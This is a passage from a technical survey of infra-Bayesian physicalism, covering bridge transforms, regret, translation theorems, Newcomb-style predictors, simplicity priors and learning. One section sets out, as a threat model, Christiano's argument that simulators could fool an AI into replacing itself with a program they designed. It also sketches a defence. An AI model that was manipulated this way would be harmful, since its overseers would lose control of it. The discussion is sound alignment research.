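The agent's experience before the decision is the same under both hypotheses, so the agent can't use it to tell them apart. If the agent presses with probability $p$, its regret is $0.1(1-p)$ under the first hypothesis and $0.4p$ under the second. For any $p$, at least one of these is 0.08 or more, however long the agent has had to learn. A class that contains both hypotheses is therefore not learnable if we define regret as we would for a Cartesian agent.

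We could instead merge them into a single hypothesis that leaves open whether $P$ runs elsewhere, as with the two versions of heaven and hell. This hypothesis is learnable, but the worst-case loss is now 0.5 for pressing the button and 0.6 for not pressing it. The agent therefore presses it, as it would under the monotonicity principle, and for the same reason as in Matolcsi's example. So even with the conservative transform, the hypotheses we choose to make learning possible can lead the agent to act as it would under the monotonicity principle.

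To turn this into a theorem, we would need a definition of regret for physicalist agents and a condition on the class of hypotheses. The condition is needed because if the whole universe were a computer that the agent could inspect, the agent could learn that a program isn't running. A natural condition is that for every hypothesis in which $P$ doesn't run, the class also allows $P$ to run somewhere without affecting anything the agent experiences. The theorem would then be that no algorithm for such a class can guarantee a lower loss under $L$ than under $L_{\max}$, even in the long run. A counterexample would be a learnable class that meets the condition but still gives the agent a useful guarantee when it avoids running $P$.

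Kosoy's claim is only about learning with confidence. A prior that favors simple hypotheses might make a hidden copy of $P$ unlikely, because describing it takes extra information, and the agent could then reasonably decide not to press the button. But its regret would still be 0.1 if the hidden copy existed, so the decision would be based on the prior and not on something the agent had learned.

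## Is there one right bridge transform, and does it extend to infinitely many programs?

The liberal and conservative transforms can disagree about whether a program is running, even when they start from the same hypothesis. Ogren suggests settling such questions with axioms, by listing the properties a bridge transform should have and proving that exactly one operation has them all. This could increase our confidence in an existing definition or lead to a better one. No one has published such a list so far. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, which Kosoy wrote for a funding application, doesn't include the problem among the main areas of current work.

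### The candidate properties

The obvious candidates are the properties that *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves for the liberal transform, together with the ones that motivated the conservative transform. For finite sets, they compare as follows:

| Property | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding $\alpha$ gives back the hypothesis | proved | holds (below) |
| Moving weight with any $s$, then deleting what falls outside $\alpha$, gives another member | proved | proved |
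| Moving weight to a smaller $\alpha$ gives another member | proved | fails |
| The transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis | fails | proved |
| A second application adds nothing | proved, up to smaller $\alpha$ | proved |
| A more informative hypothesis adds no possibilities | proved | fails |
| A more detailed description of physics adds no possibilities | proved | fails |
| Physical detail unrelated to the programs doesn't affect what runs | proved | unchecked |
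| Mixing hypotheses before the transform never removes possibilities | proved | fails (below) |
| If hypotheses share no physical states, we can mix them before or after | proved | fails (below) |
| We can add a mathematical fact before or after | proved | unchecked |
| We can leave out programs that are functions of others | proved | unchecked |
| Small changes to a hypothesis have small effects | proved | fails (below) |

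The entries marked "below" are not in the published work, but short arguments settle them.

Discarding $\alpha$ gives back the hypothesis because every member of the liberal transform lies below a maximal member, which has at least as much weight on each pair $(y,x)$. The conservative transform keeps these maximal members, and we can reduce their weights to match any member of the hypothesis.

For mixing, we can use the two oppositely wired lamps from before. If we transform each hypothesis and mix the results equally, one possibility is that the output is 0, red and green have probability 1/2 each, and $\alpha=\{0\}$. If we mix first, the color no longer has to depend on the output. We could then enlarge $\alpha$ to $\{0,1\}$, so the conservative transform excludes the possibility with $\alpha=\{0\}$.

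Applying the conservative transform to a mixture of hypotheses can give a different result from mixing their transforms, even when the hypotheses share no physical states. The transform moves weight with the same function $s$ throughout a hypothesis, while two separate transforms can each use their own. For example, the earlier maximal member for the lamp that is red with probability 0.8 or 0.5 has weight 0.48 on output 0, $\alpha=\{0\}$ and red, and 0.2 on each color with output 1 and $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. Changing output 1 to 0 gives another member. Suppose we mix in a second hypothesis, with its own physical state, under which both outputs have probability exactly 1/2. Its only full distribution has $\alpha=\{y\}$, so any $s$ that changes an output deletes some of its weight. To keep all of that weight, we must leave the first hypothesis's weight in place too. But without moving weight, we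 can't get 0.48 on $\alpha=\{0\}$ together with 0.2 on output 0 and green, as the changed member does, because that much green requires output 0 to be certain, and the maximal member then has only 0.3 on $\alpha=\{0\}$.

The conservative transform can also jump when a hypothesis changes only slightly. Suppose a lamp flickers with probability $\delta$ if a program outputs 0 and $2\delta$ if it outputs 1. One maximal member of the liberal transform is:

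| Output $y$ | Manifest facts $\alpha$ | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | steady | $(1-\delta)/2$ |
| 1 | {0, 1} | steady | $(1-2\delta)/2$ |
| 1 | {0, 1} | flickers | $\delta$ |

We can't enlarge $\alpha$ in the first row. If we did, swapping the two outputs would put weight $\delta$ on output 0 with a flicker and some weight on output 1, but the first weight is allowed only if output 0 is certain. So the conservative transform allows the program to run with a probability of about 1/2 for any small positive $\delta$, while at $\delta=0$ it implies that the program certainly doesn't run. If output 1 makes a flicker $K$ times as likely instead of twice, the probability for small positive $\delta$ is about $1-1/K$.

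### What the axioms could determine

The properties proved for the liberal transform don't determine it uniquely. An operation that always sets $\alpha=\{y\}$, so that every program always runs, also has all of them, but it is useless for finding out what the universe computes.

Call an operation $T$ *admissible* if, for every $\Theta$, (1) $T(\Theta)$ is an ultracontribution with $y\in\alpha$, (2) moving the weight of a member of $T(\Theta)$ with any $s$ and deleting what falls outside $\alpha$ gives another member of $T(\Theta)$, and (3) discarding $\alpha$ from $T(\Theta)$ gives back $\Theta$. The liberal transform is the largest admissible operation. Take any member of $T(\Theta)$, move its weight with any $s$ and delete what falls outside $\alpha$. The result is still in $T(\Theta)$, so discarding $\alpha$ gives a member of $\Theta$, which is the condition for belonging to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$.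 This uniqueness theorem is not very informative, since it nearly repeats the definition.

Similarly, the conservative transform is the smallest admissible operation that gives the same expected loss as the liberal transform whenever the loss function obeys the monotonicity principle. Such a loss never decreases as $\alpha$ grows, so it reaches its worst case at a maximal member of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$. The conservative transform keeps all of these members, so the two expected losses are equal. Now suppose that an admissible $T$ also agrees with the liberal transform on all such losses. Then every maximal member of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ must lie at or below some member of $T(\Theta)$. Since $T(\Theta)$ is inside $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, the two members must be equal. So $T(\Theta)$ contains all the maximal members and, because $T$ is admissible, the rest of $\mathrm{CBr}(\Theta)$.

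No admissible operation can both respect refinement and let an agent be certain that a program isn't running. In the earlier counterexample with a single physical state, assuming that the output is 1 forces $\alpha=\{1\}$ under any admissible operation. If the operation respects refinement, $\alpha=\{1\}$ must remain possible when we drop the assumption, so the agent can't rule out that the program runs.

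Continuity has the same effect on any admissible operation that agrees with the liberal transform on monotone losses. The operation's output must contain the members from the flickering lamp for every $K$, and also their limits as $\delta$ goes to 0, so at $\delta=0$ it must allow the program to run with probability 1.

Before anyone can prove uniqueness, several choices are needed:

- **The functions $s$.** As mentioned earlier, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions the use of every function from $\Gamma$ to itself. We could instead allow only functions that change each program's output separately. With fewer conditions to meet, the liberal transform could only stay the same or grow. With a single program nothing changes, so one-program examples can't tell us which version is right.
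- **The losses.** If we only care about monotone losses, the two transforms are equivalent and there is nothing to choose between them.
- **A rule that prevents $\alpha$ from being too small.** The result about total variation distance is a natural candidate, but it only covers one program with two outputs. If we keep only those members of the liberal transform where $\alpha$ has at most two elements, the result still has every property proved for the liberal transform and also satisfies this rule.

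A stronger rule covers every finite $\Gamma$. Suppose the hypothesis gives a distribution $\phi_y$ over physical states for each computational universe $y$, and leaves $y$ open. The upper probability that $\alpha=\Gamma$ should then be

$$\sum_{x\in\Phi}\min_{y\in\Gamma}\phi_y(x).$$

The liberal transform satisfies this rule, by the same argument as for one program. A precise version of the uniqueness question is whether any other admissible operation satisfies the rule and has all the properties proved for the liberal transform.

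### Infinitely many physical states

The proof that the liberal transform is continuous builds the transform from simpler operations, including an intersection over all functions $s$. If we change each of two ultracontributions by at most $\varepsilon$, their intersection changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of elements in the underlying set, because subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the weight of every element brings a member of the old intersection into the new one. This bound is useless when the underlying set is infinite.

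Continuity fails there. Suppose the physical state is the position of a pointer on a scale from 0 to 1. Under hypothesis $\Theta_n$, the pointer is at 0 if a program outputs 0 and at $1/n$ if it outputs 1. The pointer reveals the output for every $n$, so the program certainly runs. As $n$ grows, $1/n$ approaches 0, so in the limit the pointer is at 0 for either output. The upper probability that the program doesn't run is 0 for every $\Theta_n$ but 1 in the limit.

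With finitely many states, two distributions must overlap more and more as they approach each other, so their total variation distance goes to 0 and the upper probability changes gradually. For the pointer, the total variation distance stays at 1 until the positions coincide.

According to Kosoy and Appel, a weaker property called *Scott-continuity* still appears to hold. It requires an operation to preserve limits when information accumulates. A hypothesis becomes more informative as its set shrinks, so for a chain $\Theta_1\supseteq\Theta_2\supseteq\dots$ the requirement is

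$$\mathrm{Br}\Big(\bigcap_n\Theta_n\Big)=\bigcap_n\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_n).$$

This follows almost immediately from the definition. A contribution belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if certain modified versions of it belong to $\Theta$, and these versions belong to the intersection exactly when they belong to every $\Theta_n$. The pointer hypotheses aren't a counterexample, because they are not nested. In a nested version, the pointer would be somewhere between 0 and $1/n$ whatever the output. Under each of these hypotheses the program may not be running, and this is still true in the limit.

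### Infinitely many programs

There are infinitely many programs, so a full theory would need an infinite $\Gamma=\Sigma^R$. Kosoy found problems with using a topology on $\Gamma$ to describe when two computational universes are close, but did not spell them out in the note that proposes an alternative. A topology does not account for how many programs a change affects, so a continuous map can let the output of a single program influence infinitely many others.

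Kosoy's alternative is a *profinite field space*. It consists of a set of indices and a finite set of values for each index, and its points assign a value to every index. For $\Gamma$, the indices are the programs and the values are their possible outputs. A map between two such spaces is allowed if:

- each new value depends on only finitely many old values;
- each old value influences only finitely many new values.

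A continuous map already satisfies the first condition. The second is the extra structure.

For example, suppose programs $P_1,P_2,\dots$ each output 0 or 1. We can replace the output of each $P_n$ with 1 if $P_n$ and $P_{n+1}$ disagree, and 0 if they agree. This is allowed because each old output influences at most two new ones. But we can't keep the output of $P_1$ and replace the output of every other $P_n$ with 1 if it disagrees with $P_1$, and 0 otherwise, because the old output of $P_1$ would influence every new one. This second map is still a homeomorphism, since it is continuous and its own inverse.

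The word "field" comes from Markov random fields. These are probability distributions for which we can connect each index to finitely many neighbors, so that its value is independent of all the others once we know the neighbors' values. Allowed maps preserve this property, but the second map above can destroy it. If the original outputs are independent coin flips with a 60% chance of 1, then $P_1$ is correlated with every other output after the map, and no finite set of neighbors accounts for these correlations.

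When there are finitely many programs, every map is allowed, so the existing theory stays the same. The natural next step is to let $s$ range over the allowed maps from $\Gamma$ to itself. These include the constant maps, so $s$ could still send any computational universe to any other.

We still need to state the theorems, specify which subsets of $\Gamma$ can serve as $\alpha$, and prove that the transform is a closed set, so that worst cases exist. The transform should also agree with the finite theory. For a finite set $R_0$ of programs, we can apply the finite transform to larger and larger sets of programs containing $R_0$ and see what beliefs about $R_0$ each result implies. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves for finite sets that treating more programs as part of $\Gamma$ can only make these beliefs more precise, so they form a shrinking chain with a limit. A good infinite transform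 should give this limit for every $R_0$. The other properties in the table would also need infinite versions, with Scott-continuity in place of continuity.

Ogren expects the generalization to be smooth and notes that an agent can ignore all but finitely many programs anyway.

### Quantum mechanics

The Born rule gives probabilities for the results of any one measurement on a quantum state, but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, such as position and momentum. A quantum state therefore doesn't give a probability distribution over complete physical states.

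*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore uses a credal set. It models an agent with a memory tape and its environment as one quantum system. A physical state lists a result for every possible measurement on this system, including measurements of the agent itself. For each policy, the initial quantum state determines the probabilities of each measurement's results, and the hypothesis allows every joint distribution that matches these probabilities. The policy is the unknown computation, so $\Gamma$ is the set of policies.

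The finite theory is enough to handle the infinitely many possible measurements. The paper applies the liberal transform to each finite set of measurements, discards the physical states and intersects the results. Since a more detailed description of physics never adds possibilities, including more measurements can only narrow the belief.

As in the many-worlds interpretation, several copies of the agent can exist with different observations. But the universe runs only some of the branches, and each branch has a definite upper probability of not being run. These upper probabilities don't match the Born rule exactly, but the paper proves bounds that put them near 1 for events with a Born probability near 0, and near 0 for events with a Born probability near 1. The match may become exact as the number of available actions grows, but this is unproved. Branches can also seem to disappear, because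 the universe may run an agent up to some point without running any continuation of its history.

The construction specifies the division between agent and environment by hand and assumes that the physics depends on the agent's policy. In a realistic hypothesis, this dependence would come from a "theory of origin" that explains how the agent arose, but nobody has formalized such a theory. Kosoy also claims that different agents' expectations stay consistent even when quantum interference between branches remains, but there is no general proof. The paper checks one such case, the Wigner's friend thought experiment, where one observer measures a particle and another measures the first observer's whole laboratory.

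Kosoy has said that the results need rechecking for the conservative transform. For any finite set of measurements, the upper probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on some history is the same under both transforms, because this event can only change from false to true as $\alpha$ grows. The difficulty arises with infinitely many measurements. Under the conservative transform, an extra measurement can add possibilities, so the intersection may exclude too much. We could take limits of expected losses instead, which would preserve the results for monotone losses, but it isn't clear that the limits exist for other losses.

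## When does a physicalist agent need no bridge rules?

The laws of physics describe fields and particles, while a Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict what its camera will show. The agent therefore needs a bridge rule, which locates the camera in the universe and translates the physical state into pixels. It also needs a rule to translate its decisions into physical events. Kosoy and Appel developed physicalism largely to avoid the complexity that these rules add to the agent's hypotheses.

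### What a bridge rule costs

Under a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's, a hypothesis that takes $n$ bits to write down has a probability of about $2^{-n}$. According to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. The motivation for a simplicity prior is that the world follows simple laws, but a Cartesian agent's hypotheses are not simple because they also include a bridge rule.

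Kosoy and Appel argue that this matters because practical learners can do much worse than an ideal Solomonoff predictor, which needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to learn a kilobyte-long rule. If an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password, each extra bit in the password adds one bit to the description of the environment but doubles the number of guesses. A 30-bit password takes about 500 million guesses on average. The agent also starts out with no reason to think that it is a robot rather than a clump of dust in outer space, since the two bridge rules are about equally hard to write down.

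The prior also puts only a small complexity penalty on strange beliefs, like the earlier one about red paperclips. Kosoy gave Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera, so that every pixel goes black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, when the strength of electromagnetism changes. If "all the pixels are black" takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the probability of the ordinary one, and nothing the agent saw before the towel counts against it. The same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of atoms. A physicalist hypothesis could describe it as the moment when the universe runs the agent's program on a black image, but it would then have to contain the program. Kosoy and Appel put the resulting complexity penalty at about the length of the agent's source code.

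The most worrying consequence is the manipulation by simulators described earlier, from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If the simulators write our AI's observations into the basic physical variables of their universe, that universe needs only a short bridge rule. If this makes the whole hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI considers it $2^{100}$ times as likely. The simulators keep the observations accurate until a moment they choose, then make the simulation predict a catastrophe unless the AI replaces itself with a program they designed. The AI may learn that the prediction was false, but only after it has complied.

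A physicalist hypothesis about our own universe incurs no complexity penalty for a bridge rule, so the simulators lose this advantage. Kosoy and Appel think such attacks would still be possible, but the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly likely. An AI might then protect itself by acting only when its plausible hypotheses agree.

They also argue that a Cartesian agent can't make proper use of theories about its own origin. It takes its existence for granted, so it doesn't count evolution's ability to explain that existence as evidence for evolution. A physicalist agent can ignore hypotheses under which the universe never runs its program, because its choices make no difference under those hypotheses.

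Kosoy and Appel have proved that in certain cases a physicalist agent evaluates its policies exactly as a Cartesian agent would. They have not proved that a physicalist agent learns faster or resists simulators better.

### Which memories count

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, a physicalist agent keeps only the pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that are compatible with its following $\pi$. If $C^\pi$ is the set of these pairs, the loss of the policy is

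$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(y,\alpha)\in C^\pi}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the members of the agent's belief. The question is how to define "compatible". Write $G_y(h)$ for the action that the agent's program $G$ takes after history $h$ in the computational universe $y$. The *naive* definition requires $G_y(h)=\pi(h)$ for every $h$. This makes the agent answerable for every run of its program, including runs on memories that somebody made up.

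Suppose the universe is blue or orange with equal probability. The agent looks twice at a sign, which always shows the true color, and then pulls a lever. The correct lever is the left-hand one in a blue universe and the right-hand one in an orange universe, and pulling the wrong lever causes a loss of 0.4. But in the blue universe, someone also runs the agent's program on an invented memory of seeing an orange sign twice, and causes a loss of 0.6 if the program chooses the right-hand lever.

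| Policy | Blue, naive | Orange, naive | Average | Blue, fair | Orange, fair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the sign | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always pull left | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Under the naive definition, the agent does better by ignoring a sign that is never wrong. An agent like this can't learn, because any policy that uses evidence also applies to copies with false evidence.

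Under the *fair* definition, the agent is responsible only for a set $H_{y\alpha}$ of histories. These meet the same conditions as the experienced histories in the selfish loss, except that the members of $\alpha$ need not agree on the agent's next action. So the universe must have run every earlier decision in the history, and any results on the agent's computer must be correct.

A pair $(y,\alpha)$ is then compatible with $\pi$ if $G_y(h)=\pi(h)$ for every $h$ in $H_{y\alpha}$.

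In the blue universe, nobody runs the program on the memory of a single orange sign. The members of $\alpha$ differ on what the program would do given that memory, so the invented memory doesn't belong to $H_{y\alpha}$. The agent now treats the invented copy's answer as outside its control. In the worst case, that copy pulls the right lever whatever the policy. This adds 0.6 to both rows of the table, and trusting the sign becomes the better policy.

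Kosoy described this to Filan as a kind of continuity, though not physical continuity. An agent that goes under general anesthesia has no gap in its history, because its sequence of observations just resumes. A memory of doing something the agent would never do doesn't count. According to *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, learning and formal guarantees still depend on assumptions such as uncorrupted memory.

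The definition counts some simulations. It requires that the universe ran each earlier decision, but not that the last observation happened outside a simulation. If the agent looked at the sign only once, the invented memory would belong to $H_{y\alpha}$, because the universe ran the decision to look. The agent would again be better off ignoring the sign. So someone who runs the program step by step from a point in its real life can still make the program responsible for what the copy does.

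Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. The only result they offer in its favor is that compatibility with $\pi$ depends only on what $\pi$ does after histories that its own actions could produce. Their translation theorems don't help choose between this definition and the naive one, since the same equalities would hold under either.

### The translation theorems

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* translates Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones and compares the losses. The basic case is a *causal law* $W$, a hypothesis of the kind used earlier for learning without resets, except that $W(\pi)$ is an ultracontribution. Each of its environments gives every destiny a fixed weight, equal to the probability of the observations in that destiny if the agent takes the actions in it. The policy only determines which destinies can occur.

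In the translation, the physical states are the destinies, and the only programs are the agent's own program applied to each possible history. A computational universe is then simply a policy. The physicalist hypothesis $\Theta_W$ leaves the policy completely open and uses $W$ to get from the policy to the destiny. Corollary 4.3 is the equality

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(y,\alpha)\in C^\pi_{\mathrm{fair}}}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\mu\in W(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[L],$$

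where $\theta$ ranges over the members of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_W)$ with the physical state discarded, and $L_{\mathrm{phys}}$ is the selfish loss built from $L$. The left side is the physicalist loss of $\pi$, and the right side is its Cartesian loss.

The proof has three main steps:

1. For a destiny $d$, the largest possible $\alpha$ is the set of all policies that would take the actions in $d$ when they see the observations in $d$. No other policy could have led to $d$. All the policies in this set are allowed because an environment gives $d$ the same weight under each of them, so we can replace one with another without leaving the hypothesis.
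2. With this $\alpha$, the universe runs exactly one copy of the agent, which lives through $d$ to the end. The selfish loss is therefore $L(d)$. Smaller sets $\alpha$ can only reduce the loss, so they don't affect the maximum.
3. The fair condition makes the actual policy agree with $\pi$ at every step of $d$. Since $d$ has the same weight under both, no other policy gives a greater total than $\pi$ itself, and $\pi$ gives the Cartesian loss.

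The earlier agent that goes into a room and sits has a loss of 0.1 in green light and 0.6 in red. If a fair coin decides the color, both sides of the equation equal 0.35.

The theorem uses all of the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many actions and observations, life has a fixed finite length, and losses are not negative.
- $W$ is causal.
- The agent has no computer, or has one that can run only the agent's own program.
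- The hypothesis puts no restriction on the agent's policy.
- Any output that $W$ predicts the agent will see on the computer matches its policy.
- The loss is the selfish one, with the liberal bridge transform and the fair definition of compatibility.

Together, causality and correct outputs mean that the computer can only repeat decisions the agent has actually made, so it can't show the agent what the agent would do in a situation it never faced.

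Corollary 4.5 allows a computer that runs other programs. A computational universe now consists of a policy together with one output for each of these programs, and the computer's displays must match both. The corollary also assumes that the outputs are not entangled with the policy. In each environment, the probability distribution over the outputs must be the same for every policy, and the environment must behave like an ordinary one once the outputs are given. The physicalist and Cartesian losses are then equal again.

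The proof shows only that the set of other programs that run lies between none of them and all of them. Both extremes imply the same facts about the agent's own program, and a selfish loss depends only on those facts.

The extra assumption rules out, for example, a program that outputs 1 exactly when the agent would turn left in some situation. It also rules out running a copy of the agent on the computer. The two theories should disagree in that case, because a Cartesian agent that simulates itself only sees a result on a screen, while a physicalist agent should expect to experience the simulation.

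These theorems are a useful check on the definitions, but they don't show that the agent can do without bridge rules in a world of particles. The physical states in $\Theta_W$ are the agent's own actions and observations, so any bridge rule is already part of $W$. No one has yet proved such a theorem for a hypothesis whose states are configurations of particles and whose description doesn't mention the agent.

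### Predictors that simulate the agent

Kosoy and Appel point out that the agreement fails for *pseudocausal* laws. Under such a law, what happens in one situation can depend on what the agent would do in another, as long as the other has some chance of occurring. If a predictor simulates the agent to find out what it would do, the simulated copy's loss may count.

For example, in the version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent first box, the agent sees whether that box is full before choosing whether to also take the second, which contains \$1,000. Suppose the agent first enters a room, and Omega has made its prediction by running the agent's program on the experience of seeing a full box there. If the program takes only the first box, Omega puts \$1 million in it. Otherwise Omega leaves it empty, except for a 1% chance of filling it anyway. We rescale the losses so that \$1,001,000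 has a loss of 0, \$1 million has 0.001, \$1,000 has 0.999 and \$0 has 1. The agent always takes both boxes if the first is empty.

| If the first box is full, the agent takes | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|
| only the first box | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| both boxes | 0.989 | 0 |

In the second row, the real agent usually finds an empty box and leaves with \$1,000. But the universe has also run the agent's program on a full box, and that simulated copy took everything. The fair definition doesn't exclude this copy, because the universe really ran the decision to enter. The selfish loss is the loss of the best-off copy, which is 0, so the physicalist agent prefers to take both boxes.

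The two theories disagree only when a simulated copy does better than the real one. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that after tails Omega simulates the agent being asked for \$100. If the agent pays when asked, the simulated copy has a loss of 1 and the real copy has a loss of 0. If it refuses, both have a loss of about 0.99. The real copy is never worse off than the simulated one, so both theories give a loss of 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing.

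The open problem is to extend Corollary 4.3 to some natural class of pseudocausal laws. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests two ways to do this.

The first is to assume that Omega stops each simulation once it has its answer. The selfish loss of an unfinished life is the loss of its worst continuation. Suppose the agent's life has one more step, in which it could lose all its money. The halted copy then has a loss of 1, so the real copy has the lower loss, and the physicalist loss of taking both boxes is 0.989, as in the Cartesian case. This works only if the halted copy's future could be bad enough. If the most it could lose were half its money, its loss would be about 0.5, still below the real copy's 0.999. A theorem would have to rule out such cases.

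The second suggestion is a loss function that isn't selfish and counts only copies in "baseline reality". The loss with hidden states might do this, because it counts a history only if the universe also runs the program for the agent's surroundings, and Omega can run $G$ on an image of a full box without simulating a room with money in it. But the copy would count if Omega simulated the whole room in enough detail.

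In some cases we can also avoid the problem by writing the hypothesis differently. The earlier treatment of counterfactual mugging leaves the prediction open and lets probability vanish when the agent contradicts it. Each possible prediction then gives every destiny a fixed weight, so Corollary 4.3 applies and the agent pays. Under this hypothesis, nature makes a guess that tends to be right, without any simulation. For the transparent box, however, the worst case can be a wrong guess, and both policies then have a loss of 0.989.

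*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* has no new translation theorem, but the old ones carry over to the conservative transform. This is because the selfish loss never decreases when $\alpha$ grows under the fair condition, and the two transforms agree on all such losses. For causal laws, the conservative transform gives a more general result. Every member of $\mathrm{CBr}(\Theta_W)$ uses exactly the set $\alpha$ from step 1, so there is always a single copy with a full life. The equality therefore holds for any selfish loss that assigns such a copy its ordinary loss, including one that averages over copies.

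The revision also changes the result for the transparent box. If the loss is the average over completed lives, taking both boxes has a loss of about 0.49. This still differs from the Cartesian 0.989, but it is high enough that the agent takes only the full box. However, the first repair relies on the best-off copy, and an average needs a separate rule for halted simulations. If the average counts each halted simulation with its worst continuation, Omega can harm the agent just by simulating it and stopping.

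### The missing simplicity prior

The argument about the added complexity of bridge rules compares the lengths of hypotheses, but there is no agreed way to measure the length of a physicalist hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lists finding a natural version of Solomonoff's prior for these hypotheses as an open problem. Kosoy told Filan that it wouldn't be hard to construct something similar, for example by replacing Solomonoff's Turing machines with machines that can consult an oracle whose answers the hypothesis leaves open.

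Kosoy has since sketched a more specific version, in which each hypothesis is a Turing machine $M$ that decides which computational universes belong to $\alpha$. The machine has two oracles, one for the actual computational universe $y$ and one for another candidate $y'$, and can query either for the output of any program. It also has a tape of random bits and a tape of "ambiguous" bits, which can take any values. It outputs YES if $y'$ belongs to $\alpha$ and NO if it doesn't, but it may output NO only if the oracles have given different outputs for at least one program it queried. The random bits make $\alpha$ random, and the ambiguous bits turn the result into a set of possible distributions. A shorter machine would have a higher prior probability.

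With two programs A and B, a machine that makes no queries must always output YES, so $\alpha=\Gamma$ and neither program runs. A machine that queries both oracles about A, and outputs NO if they disagree, describes a universe that runs A and not B. The restriction on NO guarantees that $y$ always belongs to $\alpha$, since two oracles for the same universe can't disagree.

This isn't yet enough for a valid hypothesis. Suppose the machine first queries only the oracle for $y$ on A. If A outputs 1, the machine compares the two oracles on B, and otherwise it always answers YES. When A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, this gives $\alpha=\{00,10\}$, so B runs and A doesn't. But whether B runs depends on A's output, so A should be running too. Kosoy adds the fewest possibilities that make the beliefs coherent. Here, those are $\alpha=\{00,10\}$ when both programs output 0, and $\alpha=\Gamma$ whatever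 the outputs are.

The sketch covers only beliefs about which programs run, given their outputs. Beliefs about the outputs themselves need a separate class of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves open whether every physicalist hypothesis should split into these two parts. The machines also don't refer to physical states. The alternative is to start with a simplicity prior over hypotheses about physics and apply the bridge transform to each. Kosoy thinks the two approaches might be roughly equivalent, but there is no proof.

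The choice matters because a hypothesis without a bridge rule may still have to contain the same information. A hypothesis implies that the universe runs $G$ only if the physical state depends on the output of $G$. If the hypothesis has to specify where in the universe this happens, that description may be as long as the bridge rule it replaces. Physicalism saves bits only if the connection follows from something short, such as simple laws together with a theory of origin, which nobody has formalized yet.

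A Cartesian agent might be able to discover physicalism, but a highly intelligent one gives it a low prior probability. A selfish physicalist agent is equivalent to a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, and describing that prior requires the agent's source code. AIXI, the ideal Cartesian agent with Solomonoff's prior, is uncomputable and so has no finite source code. A computable agent's intelligence relative to Solomonoff's prior can't exceed the length of its shortest description, so a highly intelligent one has long source code, which makes physicalism improbable under its prior. For the same reason, an intelligent physicalist agent gives a low probability to the Cartesian picture.

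Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring length relative to the agent's own source code, which would make both pictures short to describe. Kosoy also told Filan that a Cartesian agent with a computer might find a short program equivalent to itself and use it to state a physicalist hypothesis. With limited computing power, intelligent agents may have short source code anyway. The penalty for switching between the two pictures might then come from the number of states the translation needs. To work this out, we would need to know how hard the bridge transform is to compute.

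## What would it mean for a physicalist agent to learn?

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* says that, with the monotonicity principle gone, the biggest hole in physicalism is the missing connection to learning theory. A Cartesian agent learns a class of hypotheses if its regret vanishes on each of them. Physicalist agents have no agreed definition of regret, so regret bounds for them cannot yet be stated. Ogren considers this the most important direction for research on the theory, because proving that an agent is safe and aligned would require regret bounds. He also suggests that a regret bound could define what makes an algorithm an agent.

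### The cheap experiment

In 2021, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggested, as a first theorem, that low regret should be achievable if an experiment that adds little loss reveals the true hypothesis. This is easy for a Cartesian agent. Suppose HeavenHell and its mirror image each have a sign showing the safe direction, and reading it adds 0.01 to the agent's loss. An agent that reads the sign and goes the safe way has regret of at most 0.01 under either hypothesis.

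For a physicalist agent, almost every term in the suggestion needs a definition. We could define regret as a policy's loss under one hypothesis minus the lowest loss any policy achieves under that hypothesis. But Cartesian learning concerns the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and a physicalist loss has no such parameter because it depends on which programs run, not when they run. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy points out that a steep time discount would merely make a physicalist agent care mostly about runs of its program on short inputs.

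It is also unclear what makes a hypothesis true. A Cartesian hypothesis is true if the environment's distributions lie in its credal sets. A physicalist hypothesis comes with its own set of physical states and includes beliefs about mathematics, so we would first have to say what to compare it with. An experiment may also reveal nothing if the universe runs the agent on several of the possible results. If one copy sees the sign point left and another sees it point right no matter which hypothesis is true, neither learns which way is safe. It is also hard to say when an experiment is "low-cost", because the experiment itself runs computations and the agent may care about those.

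Kosoy and Appel hoped that a theorem of this kind would also support their fair definition of counterfactuals, but they didn't publish one.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy posted a much more detailed proposal in March 2025, ten days before Ogren's article. It drops the goal of learning physics, which is impossible in general because of traps. The agent instead learns what programs output. It can think about a fatal action without dying, so with enough computing power it can experiment as much as it likes, if we ignore the side effects of the computations.

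The agent still has beliefs about physics, in the form of a fixed prior. If it believes that going left is safe with probability 0.7, it should go left, even though it may end up in hell. The agent fails to learn only if it has enough time to work out the consequences of its prior and goes right anyway. An agent that learns enough mathematics therefore approximates a Bayesian planner with the same physical prior, including the planner's responses to later observations. The value of this guarantee depends on the quality of the prior. The proposal also avoids the question of whether an agent can learn that a program isn't running, because the prior already covers which programs run.

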